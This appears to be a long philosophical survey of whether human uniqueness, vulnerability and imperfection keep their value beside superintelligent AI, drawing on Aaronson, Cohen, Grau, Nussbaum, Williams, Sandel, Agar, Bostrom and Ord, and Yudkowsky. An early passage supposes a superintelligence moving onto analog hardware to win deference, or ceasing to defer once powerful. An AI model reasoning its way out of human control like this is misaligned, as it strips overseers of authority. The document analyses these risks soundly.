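The commenter Ben Standeven pointed out that if quantum detail makes something precious, then bacteria are precious too. Aaronson replied that he values intelligent behaviour and uncopyability when the two are hard to separate. This rules out bacteria, which are not intelligent. It also rules out a digital AI that takes random numbers from a lava lamp, because the AI would behave just as intelligently without the lamp. His 2013 essay discusses a similar machine that breaks ties by tracking a gerbil's movements in a box. He considers the gerbil the most serious objection to his view, since it seems absurd that a rodent could give a computer freedom. He answers that the computer would work without the gerbil, whereas the brain's noise may be inseparable from its thinking.

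**An AI on noisy analog hardware.** Suppose engineers built an AI whose thinking was as hard to separate from its noise as ours may be. Aaronson accepts that it would be unwise to destroy it. The rule protects people from digital machines, but if this AI were also far more intelligent than people, the rule would give other AI systems no clear reason to put human wishes ahead of that AI's. A digital superintelligence that wanted the same deference could try to move onto such hardware.

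Aaronson's 2013 essay compares deleting an emulated mind to damaging property, at worst, if other copies exist, and to murder if it is the last copy. If doctors could back people up, and a woman who made a backup on Sunday were killed on Wednesday, then by this standard the world would lose only three days of her thoughts. Most people would say she had been murdered, and knowing that someone with her memories would wake up on Thursday would probably not have made her calm about being killed. Aaronson can reply that such backups may be impossible for biological brains. But if killing her would be wrong even with a backup, it must be wrong for some reason other than that she can't be copied.

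Vanessa Kosoy describes a thought experiment in the comments on Aaronson's podcast post. A scientist secretly replaces the unknown quantum states in a baby's brain with states he has prepared and recorded. The baby, Alice, grows up normally, marries Bob and has three children. She can be copied only until an explosion destroys the scientist's records. It is hard to believe that Bob should love her less before the explosion than after it.

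Aaronson has said he would change his speculations without apology if the evidence went against them. That is a good attitude in a scientist, but it makes the proposal fragile as a safety measure. A superintelligence would be well placed to discover whether brains have a clean digital layer that could be copied. If they do, it would lose its reason for deferring to people just when it was powerful enough to ignore them. Developers could train it to defer whatever it discovered, but they would then need a different justification for doing so.

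### Keeping a valuable thing when a better one is available

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher who spent much of his career defending socialism, thought that people should often keep valuable things even when they could replace them with more valuable ones. According to the *Editor's Preface* to the book that contains his essay on the subject, he began to work out this view after someone proposed that his college, All Souls, accept outside money.

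Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, distinguishes valuing a thing for the amount of value in it from valuing it as the particular thing it is. Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly better one. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should agree. Cohen thinks replacing the statue would treat it as a mere container for beauty. He also recognises that we value some things for their special relation to us, and he argues that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve them all. This bias towards keeping existing valuable things is not absolute, as Ralf Bader's review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* explains, so a sufficiently great improvement could still justify a replacement.

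Some moral theories hold that only the total amount of happiness or achievement counts. If artificial minds could produce more of it with the same resources, these theories seem to recommend replacing people with them. Cohen's view gives a reason to refuse even if the new minds would be better.

Critics doubt that Cohen's examples require a new principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a theory aiming for the best overall outcome can count a thing's history as part of its value. If the old statue scores 100 for beauty and 20 for its history, a new one that scores 110 for beauty isn't better overall. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) agrees that Cohen's own cases don't favour his view over more standard ones, but argues that a specially constructed case, Mirrored Histories, does.

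Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, looks for an explanation of why we should keep valuable things, and finds Cohen's incomplete. A sandcastle can be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to preserve it forever. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to keep it if a better one is available. Nebel also imagines that scholars find a distinguished later philosopher's forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. If they could recover the original only by destroying the forgery, they should probably do so, but Cohen's principle gives them a reason to preserve only the forgery, because that is the one that exists.

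The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we have reason to preserve something because we value it. This explains why a pleasant sensation can be replaced, since we rarely get attached to a particular moment of pleasure. But it gives us no reason to protect a distant wilderness that nobody has seen. Nebel instead proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we should preserve them when this is good for them. Killing a man to make room for a happier one is bad for the man who dies. On a view that many philosophers accept, coming into existence isn't better for anyone than never existing, so the happier man's existence can't make up for the harm to the man who was killed.

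Nebel's account fits people very well. It fits statues less easily, because it requires that melting a statue down is bad for the statue itself and not just for the people who admire it. Nebel accepts this claim, but many readers will not.

### Loving a particular person

The owners of a dog called Missy funded a $2.3 million project to clone her. Grau reports that they knew the clone would not be Missy but hoped it would have what they loved about her. It is harder than it looks to say what they loved, and harder still when the loved one is a person.

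*The Individual as an Object of Love* (2023) uses Dante's love for Beatrice to describe two well-known problems with the natural view that we love people for their qualities, such as kindness or wit. If her qualities justify his love, he seems to have the same reason to love anyone else who has them. If he meets someone who has more of them, he should love that person instead. Yet we would think poorly of a husband who left his wife for a slightly wittier woman, and worse of one who said that reason required it.

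Suppose a machine destroys a man's wife while she sleeps and leaves an exact duplicate in her place. The duplicate has the same laugh and temper, and seems to remember their wedding. If he loved only his wife's qualities, he has lost nothing. Grau argues in *Love and History* that love depends on history in a way that makes the loved person irreplaceable. The duplicate was not at the wedding, so the husband has reason to grieve when he finds out, even if he later comes to love the duplicate for the life they go on to share.

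The husband's grief may be reasonable even if nothing he could ever observe has changed, because people often care about facts they can't observe. Most of us would want our friends to like us, not just to act exactly as if they did. A sceptic who calls his grief a mistake has a stronger case if the machine leaves the wife alive and makes a second person from the same scan. People who think identity consists in a pattern of memories and character will say that both women were at the wedding. If they are right, the husband can't decide which of them to love by asking who shared his past.

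McGinn, by contrast, argues in *The Value of a Life* that part of a life's value comes from its being unique, so a person's life would be worth less in a world full of people exactly like them. Similarly, he says, losing one of two identical species is less bad than losing a species that has no double. This is plausible as an account of what the world loses, since a library that burns its only copy of a book does more harm than one that burns a spare. But it is much less plausible as an account of what a person means to those who love them. When parents lose one of two identical twins, the surviving twin doesn't replace the one who died, and wouldn't even if the two had been more alike.

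If Grau is right, whether a loved one is irreplaceable doesn't depend on the no-cloning theorem. Even if anyone could copy a woman, she would still be irreplaceable to her husband, because no copy could have lived her part of their past. Being impossible to copy also isn't enough to give something irreplaceable value, since a puddle contains quantum detail that nobody could copy, yet people don't mind losing it.

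### Traits, individuals and existing AI systems

Keeping a person and keeping a human trait can require opposite choices. Suppose Ann is very forgetful. Giving her a perfect memory would keep Ann but remove her forgetfulness, while replacing her with a forgetful stranger would do the reverse. Grau's and Nebel's accounts mainly give reasons to keep Ann. They support refusing to replace people with better minds, but they don't show that people should refuse to improve themselves if they would remain the same person.

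Conservatism can apply to some traits. Nebel suggests that it would be a real loss if people could no longer feel sexual pleasure, even if they gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure. In this case we would want to keep a kind of experience rather than a particular one. Someone could say the same about being surprised or making mistakes. But the argument works only for traits that are already valuable. Cruelty and dementia are human traits too, and nobody wants to conserve them, so anyone who defends human imperfection this way must first show what is good about it.

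None of these accounts gives human beings special treatment as such. Cohen's bias favours whatever valuable things already exist. It counts against replacing people with a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist, but it would also count against replacing an existing, valuable AI system with a better one. Scheffler's version would give users attached to an old chatbot a reason to want it kept. On Nebel's, the case for keeping an AI would depend largely on whether things can go well or badly for it and whether it is worth caring about for its own sake.

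It is also less clear what someone would have to preserve. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, each in a different conversation. If the valuable individual is the model, ending a conversation destroys nothing irreplaceable, and a single stored copy is enough. If it is the exchange between one user and one running copy, Grau's reasoning could apply, because that exchange has its own history. A user who has talked to the same AI companion for ten years might not accept a new copy with the same personality. Giving the new copy a record of the old conversations would make it more like the perfect duplicate, which people disagree about.

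### When people learn that a machine made it

To test whether people value a work's origin, researchers can keep the work the same and change who people think made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people paintings that were all made by AI, but randomly labelled some of them as human work. People liked the paintings with the human label more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth. A second study in the paper found the same pattern.

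*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports a similar penalty across six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants rated art lower when it had an AI label, even if they said they couldn't tell it from human work or believed that a person had collaborated with the AI.

The result also holds for poetry. Porter and Machery (2024) asked people who were not poetry experts to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. They were right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, with 696 people, readers gave lower ratings to poems described as AI-written than to poems described as human-written. Overall, though, they rated the AI's poems higher than the famous poets'. All these experiments used older systems, but the effect of a label doesn't depend on how good the system is, because the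 work stays the same whichever label it carries.

Some of this looks like prejudice. The same poem has the same rhythm whoever wrote it, so a reader who finds the rhythm clumsier after seeing an AI label has made a mistake. In the second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, people's general attitudes to AI also affected how much the label changed their ratings of profundity and worth. But a dislike of AI companies, for example, has little bearing on whether a particular painting is profound.

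Other judgements can reasonably depend on the label. A poem about a dead child may move us because we take it to express a parent's grief. Learning that nobody was grieving is relevant, just as it would be relevant to the owner of a wedding ring to learn that a jeweller had swapped it for a copy. The effort people thought had gone into a painting also influenced how much the label changed their liking for it. That isn't obviously irrational, since we admire a climber who reaches a summit more than a passenger who gets there by helicopter. But these reasons support a lower rating only for what a work expresses or achieves, not for its colours or rhymes, and a single overall score combines all of these.

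The experiments also can't show whether Aaronson is right about why people care. They compare human work with machine work, but nobody can rerun the person who made the human work, so either difference could explain people's preference. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the AI was permanently deleted after making a single picture. If Aaronson is right, people should value that picture more than one from an AI that is still running. If they marked both down equally, they would be reacting to the pictures being machine-made rather than to the AI's ability to make another.

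## Whether vulnerability and imperfection make human goods possible

Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things protects a human weakness only if the weakness is good for something. Many philosophers think some weaknesses are, because other good things depend on them. Their arguments mostly run like this:

1. Some good, such as courage, is possible only for beings with a certain limit, such as being easy to hurt.
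2. Removing the limit would therefore remove the good.
3. So a life without the limit would lack that good.

If the first step is true, the limit is constitutive and the rest follows. But that doesn't show that anyone should keep the limit. Bierson notes in *And All Shall Be Changed* that several skills, including firefighting, have value only because we are mortal. Yet nobody lights fires to preserve the skill of firefighting. Defenders of a limit must also show that the good outweighs the limit's harm and that a milder limit wouldn't serve as well.

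### Courage and the risk of harm

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus immortality if he stays on her island. He admits that his wife, Penelope, is less beautiful than Calypso and will one day die, but he longs to go home and insists on it even if the journey means more suffering, as Dickinson College Commentaries explains. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses his choice in her essay *Transcending Humanity* and argues that the excellences we admire in people belong to a life with human limits.

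In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), which Fischer discusses in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (1999), Martha Nussbaum argues that some virtues depend on human vulnerability. Courage, she writes, is a way of acting in the face of death, so Homer's gods can't have it. Moderation matters because too much food or drink can make us ill. Justice is urgent because people need food to live, and children need their parents to survive. Without such needs, she thinks, human relationships would become as optional and playful as they are among the gods.

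Odysseus's refusal of Calypso's offer is weaker evidence than it seems that vulnerability makes human goods possible. She offers him immortality only if he stays on her island, and Homer doesn't tell us whether he would have accepted it at home with an immortal Penelope. Odysseus is also willing to risk shipwreck to get home, but he never suggests that the danger makes home better.

Fischer replies to Nussbaum that someone who can't die can still risk terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from the people she loves. He adds that an immortal would have good reason to work at her marriage, since the pain of its failure could last indefinitely. Nussbaum herself had set a weaker condition for courage in an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, requiring a risk of serious harm but not necessarily of death. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes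 her as writing, "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage."

Bierson thinks courage would still matter much less to beings who are nearly safe, just as it matters less to a soldier after retirement. He argues that the gods would not care if someone called them cowards about dangers they will never face, any more than he minds being unable to hunt with a spear. He is probably right, but when people need less courage, it is usually because their lives have become safer, and few regard that as a loss.

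A virtue such as generosity may require only a slight limit on the person who has it. Bierson recalls the poor widow in Luke's Gospel, whose small gift is more generous than the large gifts of the rich. Giving ten dollars is a greater sacrifice for someone who has only ten dollars than for someone who has a thousand. But a millionaire can still be generous by giving more. Only a person with infinite wealth could never make a sacrifice by giving money away.

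A cure for ageing would not make anyone immortal, since people could still drown or die in falls. A woman who expects to live another 50 years and runs into a burning house with a 1% chance of dying there gives up, on average, half a year of life. If she expected to live another 1,000 years, she would give up ten years on average. By that measure the rescue would take more courage, though fewer people might be willing to attempt it. To remove the risk of death, people would need something like the backups that digital minds could have.

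### The tedium of endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would be unbearable. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years, and everything that could happen to a woman of her character and make sense to her has already happened. She has become cold and bored. She refuses to take more of the elixir and dies.

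Williams thinks that people keep going because of what he calls categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive. A man who wants to finish a novel or see his daughter grow up has such a reason, whereas he wants a toothache to stop only on the assumption that he will be alive. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, sets out the problem as a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually use up everything that interests someone like her. If it changes enough for other things to interest her, the person who enjoys them will no longer be Elina.

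Behrendt finds another danger that Williams mentions only briefly in his essay. The world changes, and a very old person may dislike what replaces the shops, manners and music she was attached to. She may then withdraw to protect what she still cares about. Behrendt distinguishes this alienation from boredom. A bored person has no desires left that give her a reason to go on, while an alienated person still has them but can't see how to pursue them in a world she no longer recognises.

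These dangers come from living for a very long time, whether or not life ever ends, so Behrendt and several other philosophers read Williams's argument as about long life rather than immortality. The argument gives no reason to think people run out of interests at 80, or even at 150, and that point would presumably vary from person to person. Elina could also choose to stop extending her life, so her story supports giving people that choice rather than imposing a limit on everyone.

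Williams may also have exaggerated how quickly interests run out. Good meals, music and the company of friends can stay enjoyable after thousands of repetitions, especially with some time in between. Forgetting also helps. Someone who no longer remembers her first visit to Venice can discover the city again, but with a perfect memory she might tire of it for good. Removing one human limit, such as mortality, can therefore make another, such as forgetting, more useful.

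The other half of the dilemma depends on how much someone can change and still be the same person. Most 60-year-olds have very different interests from the ones they had at six, and we don't think a child dies by growing up. If people can survive that much change in 54 years, it is hard to see why they could not survive similar changes spread over several centuries. Williams can reply that after enough such changes, only a chain of intermediate selves would connect the oldest self to the youngest, and that a young person has little reason to look forward to a life so far from anything she now wants.

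### Accepting what is given

Nussbaum and Williams are concerned with vulnerability and mortality, but a limit on control may matter too. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Michael Sandel (2004) objects to genetic enhancement even if it is safe and available to everyone. He worries that a "drive to mastery" leaves no room for seeing talents as gifts, which people can develop but did not create. Sandel argues that parenthood teaches this attitude best because parents can't choose what their children will be like. He calls it "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May.

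Later in the article, Sandel says that people who had designed their talents would find it hard to feel indebted for them. He expects this to change humility, responsibility and solidarity. A woman who knows her quick mind is partly luck has a reason to share its rewards with people who were less lucky. If everyone's abilities were chosen, she might think people deserved less help when they or their parents had chosen badly.

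Sandel wants to preserve a limit on how far people choose superb abilities, but he doesn't object to the abilities themselves. He sees a child born with an astonishing memory as just as much a gift as any other child. He doesn't say exactly how much choice is too much, but he accepts medical treatment and thinks parents have a duty to help their children develop their talents. He also thinks many ambitious parents already push too hard.

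His argument is most convincing when one person chooses for another. In one of his examples, a business executive wants a memory drug so that she can learn Mandarin before moving to Shanghai. She may be in too much of a hurry, but she is choosing for herself, so she isn't failing to accept a child as he is. Even parents who had picked a good memory for their son would have to be open to what he did with it, since he might use it to learn football statistics.

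### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a limit on human enhancement. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes him as rejecting radical enhancement but endorsing moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to what is currently humanly possible. He would accept a treatment that made someone as fast as today's elite athletes, but not one that made them far faster than Usain Bolt. His other reference points are Albert Einstein for intellect and Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997, for lifespan.

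Agar's reason is species-relativism, his term for the view that members of one species may be right to value experiences and ways of life that would have no value for members of another. To use an invented case, if a mother's mind ran a thousand times as fast as her son's, the three seconds he takes to tell her about his day would feel to her like 50 minutes. A conversation that once delighted her would become a chore, though her son had not changed. Agar makes a similar claim about achievements, since spectators can imagine themselves running like a human champion but not like a racing car.

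The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) reconstructs Agar's argument formally. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. People are right to value some experiences that beings of another kind might not value.
2. Radical enhancement would probably turn people into beings of another kind.
3. People should judge such a change by human values.
4. They therefore have a reason to refuse it.

The blog also highlights Agar's use of the precautionary principle, the idea that we should avoid risking a serious loss when the outcome is uncertain. The enhanced mother might gain other experiences that more than make up for the lost conversations, but she can't be sure in advance, and afterwards it may be too late to go back.

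Blackford doubts the second premise. Agar relies on biologists' usual definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders, and predicts that radical enhancement would create barriers to reproduction. But a person who had stopped ageing could still marry and have children with someone who hadn't. Falao (2016) similarly objects in *From Humanity to Posthumanity* that someone full of electronic implants might still be genetically identical to an ordinary human. It is unclear whether she would have stopped being human, and why it would matter if she had.

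Agar's argument doesn't need this premise. The mother's problem is that her son bores her, which would be just as bad if she were still biologically human. Blackford observes that Agar's main worries about very long lives don't depend on a change of species either. Agar fears that people would become more afraid of death, grow away from the people and causes they love, and lose their sense of being the same person.

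The table sets out what each of the arguments so far requires.

| What people would keep | The limit it needs | How much of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Something serious to lose | Serious pain or loss may be enough without death |
| Generosity with money | Finite wealth | Any finite amount |
| Reasons to go on living | An end before those reasons run out | No fixed lifespan, and perhaps only the option of stopping |
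| Openness to the unbidden | Limited control over what one's children are like | Some, with medicine and ordinary upbringing allowed |
| Experiences shared with other people | Abilities not too far from theirs | Roughly the present human range, if others stay as they are |

In the last row's example, if the son's mind also ran a thousand times as fast, their conversations could be as good as before. Agar's argument is therefore stronger against individuals enhancing themselves alone than against a whole society doing so together.

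### Whose standpoint counts

Such goods may be valuable only to human beings, or they may be goods that any sufficiently intelligent mind ought to recognise. If the latter is true, a superintelligence that saw no value in human friendship would be making a mistake, as it would if it got a sum wrong. On Agar's view, it might not be mistaken, because human friendship would be like the child's drawing on the refrigerator, precious only to those attached to it.

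Blackford contrasts Agar with the futurist Ted Chu, who judges humanity from the standpoint of the whole cosmos. Chu thinks human happiness matters only as a step towards the larger purpose of creating new beings that carry evolution forward across the universe. Blackford replies that it isn't clear that any such purpose exists. Even if one did, it is hard to see why it should have authority over people who don't share it.

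Williams goes further in *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death. He argues that humanity can't be insignificant from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. When we give other humans special consideration, we are saying that they matter to us, not that they matter most in the cosmos. Williams thinks that "she's a human being" is a reason we can properly act on without a deeper one.

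Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after a fair assessment, that the world would be better without us. Some people might accept the aliens' reasoning and help them. He thinks the right question to ask these people is which side they are on. The example also applies to the proposal that a superintelligence should take our place because its mind is better than ours.

Critics object that a racist could ask the same question. Williams answers that racists usually feel they have to invent facts about the people they despise, which suggests that skin colour doesn't work as a reason even for them. That may be true of many racists, but some simply say they prefer their own kind, and it isn't clear what Williams could say to them. His essay is also less useful against enhancement than against replacement, because a woman who wants a better memory is not siding with invaders.

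Falao argues against Agar that being human doesn't oblige people to stay human, and that it is circular to preserve the present state because it is the present state. This objection would succeed if Agar's only reason for keeping human values were that humans value them. But an argument from one's own values doesn't have to be circular. A man might refuse a pill that would make him stop caring about his friends, even if he knew he wouldn't miss them afterwards. He refuses for his friends' sake, not because his present values are his own. Agar can defend a particular good in a similar way, as long as he says what is good about it.

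Blackford raises a more damaging objection, that even if people should judge by human values, those values may favour change. He reports an exchange in which Scheffler says that we should embrace our mortality, because no endless life could contain human values as we know them, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Humans have long dreamed of flying and of living for ever. If wanting to escape human limits is itself a typical human desire, judging by human values doesn't require us to keep those limits.

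### The reversal test, tried on memory

Most people who dislike the idea of a much better memory would also dislike having a worse one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, find this combination suspicious because it implies that human memory is already at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few possible levels of memory are likely to be local optima, so nobody should assume that ours is one.

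Suppose the average adult can recall ten of the twenty main points in an article a week after reading it, and a safe, cheap treatment would raise this to twelve. A critic says the treatment would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord would then ask whether it would be good to lower the figure to eight. If the critic says no, she has to explain why ten is better than both eight and twelve. If she can't, she probably favours ten only because it is what people have now, which Bostrom and Ord call status quo bias.

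"The Reversal Test" considers four reasons someone might give for thinking that human intelligence is already at the best level. She could say that evolution has already produced the best level, but evolution favours whatever leads to more descendants, and our ancestors did not need to read. They also had less food, so a larger brain was harder to sustain. She could point to the effort of adapting, such as rewriting school curricula, but people would make that effort once and keep the benefits. She could appeal to unknown risks, but there may also be unknown benefits, and smarter people might be better at preventing disasters. Or she could worry that enhancement would turn people into someone else, but that is hard to believe of a change from ten points to twelve.

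The critic might do better to argue that forgetting is useful. People who remembered every insult might find it harder to forgive, and a widow who could relive her husband's last day in perfect detail might never recover from it. If the critic is right, she should ask whether forgetting even more would be better, and for insults she may well say yes. She could want to remember more names and fewer insults without contradicting herself. The reversal test works best when a trait varies along one scale, and memory probably varies along several.

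To deal with the costs of change and similar worries, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Here it is with the same figures:

1. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and lowers recall from ten points to eight. Doctors offer a permanent treatment that brings it back to ten. Almost everyone would want it.
2. Years later, the poison begins to disappear. The treatment still works, so recall will rise from ten points to twelve unless someone intervenes.
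3. The only way to stay at ten is to put poison back in the water, or to cause the same damage by other means. Almost nobody would do so.

If it would be wrong to go back to ten, twelve must be better than ten, all things considered. But then it should also be good to move from ten to twelve when there has never been any poison. The critic could reply that people in the story have had years to get used to the treatment, but it is hard to believe this alone justifies judging the two cases differently.

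Not every change passes the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because doors, cars and clothes are made for people of the present height. Some opponents of enhancement can also pass the test. Bostrom and Ord note that Sandel seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so he isn't defending the status quo. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to lifespan in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The Council worried that very long lives might be worth less, and asked whether people already lived too long. It then said it would not want to shorten the average life, but did not explain why the present length should be about right.

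The reversal test is a weaker objection to Agar, who would accept the move from ten to twelve. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of settings is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Memory might be best at twice its present level and terrible at a thousand times that level.

Bostrom and Ord extend the argument by repeating the story. Each new poison leads to a new treatment, and when the poison fades, people have better memories than before. If each round improves memory by a fifth, twenty rounds make it about 38 times as good. They ask at which round people should have refused the treatment or kept the poison.

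It is hard to name a step that people would reject, but that doesn't prove that all the steps together are an improvement. The people who approve the last step are not the ones who approved the first. Their values may have shifted a little each time, as a language can become unrecognisable over a thousand years even though every generation understood its parents. If the people at the start would have hated the result and the people at the end love it, their approval of each step doesn't settle whose opinion should count.

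### Preferring what people cannot change

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Since nobody has been able to avoid death, praise of mortality may reflect an adaptive preference.

Status quo bias differs somewhat from sour grapes. A person with status quo bias may turn down a better option within reach, whereas the fox would presumably eat the grapes if someone handed them to him. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with a reliable supply preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others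 had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their unreliable supply and 5.8% wanted the reliable one. Customers may have adapted in sensible ways, for example by buying a generator, so no single survey proves that people are biased. Bostrom and Ord rely on the many other experiments with similar results.

The origin of a preference doesn't show that it is wrong, though. Some deaf people decline hearing implants because they value their sign language and the community that uses it. They would probably not have discovered these goods if they had been able to hear, but the goods are just as real. It would be a mistake to dismiss their choice as sour grapes without considering what they have gained.

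A better check is to ask people who have lived both with and without the limit. Very few people who have had their short sight corrected want it back. This check is not yet possible for mortality or for a memory 38 times as good. Bostrom and Ord recognise that supporters of enhancement may also be biased, in favour of whatever is new.

### Disease and dementia

Caring for a husband with dementia can bring out great patience and love in his wife, but nobody would give a healthy man the disease to make his wife more patient. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, whom Bierson quotes, expected heaven to contain no misery to pity and was happy to think that compassion would disappear too.

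When a good consists in responding well to something bad, the bad thing may not be worth keeping to preserve that good. Compassion for people with cancer is one of the best things about a world with cancer, but a world without cancer would be better. The argument from constitutive limits is more promising for goods that people would still want in a world where nothing had gone wrong, such as surprise or the pleasure of solving a hard problem.

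Sandel himself excludes disease by saying that medicine allows a child's natural capacities to flourish and doesn't override them. This works well for a broken leg but less well for height, as one of his examples suggests. Some parents of short, healthy boys asked why it should matter whether a child is short because he lacks growth hormone or because his parents are short, since he faces the same difficulties either way. Many doctors agreed, and by 1996 about 40% of growth hormone prescriptions were for children without a medical problem.

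Age-related memory loss is just as hard to classify. Sandel admits that a drug to reverse it would fall between remedy and enhancement, because it would cure no disease but would restore an ability people once had. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford cites, points out that evolution has done little to keep us healthy in old age, because what happens after people have had children hardly affects which genes they pass on. If that is why a woman of 75 keeps losing words, the loss serves no purpose. It would be strange to offer her the drug only if a doctor classified her condition as a disease.

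It is more useful to ask what a particular limit does for the people who have it. A failure of memory may help a man stay close to his brother if he forgets an old quarrel, but not if he forgets who his brother is.

### Challenge without misery

In a series of LessWrong posts around the start of 2009, Yudkowsky tried to describe what people should want from a future in which they could remove any limit they liked. He calls the subject fun theory. He starts from the fact that people enjoy difficulty. Nobody would buy a video game with a button that wins it at once. A good future should therefore leave people with hard things to do, but it doesn't follow that they need toothache, poverty or Alzheimer's disease.

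He is less sure about sorrow. He thinks a life in which nothing ever goes wrong makes a dull story, and he doesn't want to remove all pain from human life straight away. But he sees no reason to keep pain so severe that it breaks people, or to leave the worst pains so much stronger than the greatest pleasures. In his view, then, many goods need some limit, but not the limits we have now.

Fun theory also offers an answer to Williams. A woman who stays 42 for ever, with the same abilities, may well run out of interesting things to do. But if she slowly became more intelligent, she could understand problems and works of art that were beyond her before, and these might last much longer than Williams supposed. She would have to change, but no faster than a child does. Yudkowsky even thinks boredom is worth protecting, because a mind that couldn't get bored might find the single most enjoyable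 moment and repeat it for ever, which most people would consider a terrible waste of a future.

His answer leaves Nussbaum's point about courage unrefuted. If doctors could repair every injury within minutes and restore everyone who died, mountaineering would still be difficult, but it would no longer take much courage. A society that wanted to keep courage would have to leave some losses permanent. It would have to explain to a grieving family why it had let their daughter stay dead, and almost any parent would choose to have her back, even if that meant giving up the courage.

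Yudkowsky also worries about what a superintelligence would leave for people to do. In Iain M. Banks's novels, humans live comfortably in a society called the Culture, while machines called Minds make nearly all the important decisions. Yudkowsky thinks this would make people minor characters in their own history. He would prefer a powerful AI to improve the background conditions of life and leave people to solve their own problems. On this view, an AI might make sure that nobody starved but let a couple work through their own marital problems, even if it could solve them better.

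### Judging a life nobody can understand

All these arguments involve comparing our lives with very different ones. Eden and Moor (2009) argue that in at least some cases, people cannot understand or properly evaluate human enhancement. They describe two paradoxes, one about an "intelligence horizon" and one about value. They conclude that it is unclear in what sense the more ambitious hopes for enhancement could, or should, be a well-defined goal.

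A man who wants to become a thousand times more intelligent faces both problems. He can't say what he would think about afterwards, because if he could follow those thoughts now, he wouldn't need the enhancement. He also can't say whether he would be better off, because his present values may not apply to a life he doesn't understand, and he doesn't yet have the values he would use to judge it later.

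If Eden and Moor are right, their argument undermines opponents of enhancement as much as supporters, because someone who can't evaluate a radically enhanced life can't know that it would be shallow or lonely. Ignorance is a reason for caution, as Agar might say, but caution also does harm, because many people will die of diseases that more intelligent doctors could have cured.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of ours with much smaller brains, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen music, poetry or jokes, so it would have missed some of the best reasons for saying yes. The example suggests that people now may be missing equally good reasons to become more intelligent. But when we conclude that the change was worth it, we rely on tastes that the tribe did not have. An *Australopithecus* who cared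 mainly about her children and her place in the group might have seen how much time some modern people spend alone and decided to stay as she was.

The problem is easier with small steps, because a person can form a fair idea of what it would be like to remember a fifth more, even if she has no idea what it would be like to remember 38 times as much. Blackford is sympathetic to radical enhancement but recommends gradual change, partly for this reason. Falao thinks even Agar could accept changes that took many generations. Volunteers could also try an enhancement for a year and report back. Their reports would be most useful for small changes, because everyone else could understand them. If a volunteer said a very large change was wonderful, others would still have to decide how much to trust that judgment, since the change would also have altered the volunteer's idea of "wonderful".

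## The worth of impractical pursuits and human effort

People devote years to impractical pursuits such as bell-ringing, model railways and questions about numbers that may never have a use. Some people defend these pursuits by arguing that they often turn out to be useful, and others by arguing that they are good in themselves. A superintelligence could take over any pursuit that people value only for its results, but someone else's better results don't replace an activity that is good in itself.

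### Useless knowledge and deceptive mazes

In 1939 Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published an essay called *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. In it he recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who had been the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, for the radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's contribution was almost negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz had detected them, and neither man cared whether the waves had a use. Flexner thought somebody was bound to invent the radio after that.

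Success stories like this can't show how often curiosity leads to something useful. We would also need to count the curious scholars whose work led nowhere, and compare their field's record with that of research that had a practical aim. The transistor, for example, came from a telephone company that wanted a better amplifier. The stories also don't explain why aiming at a goal should ever make it harder to reach.

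The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman offer an explanation in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), which draws on their experiments with simulated robots in a maze. A computer starts with robots that move more or less at random. It lets each one drive for a fixed time, scores it, makes slightly altered copies of the best scorers, and repeats this many times.

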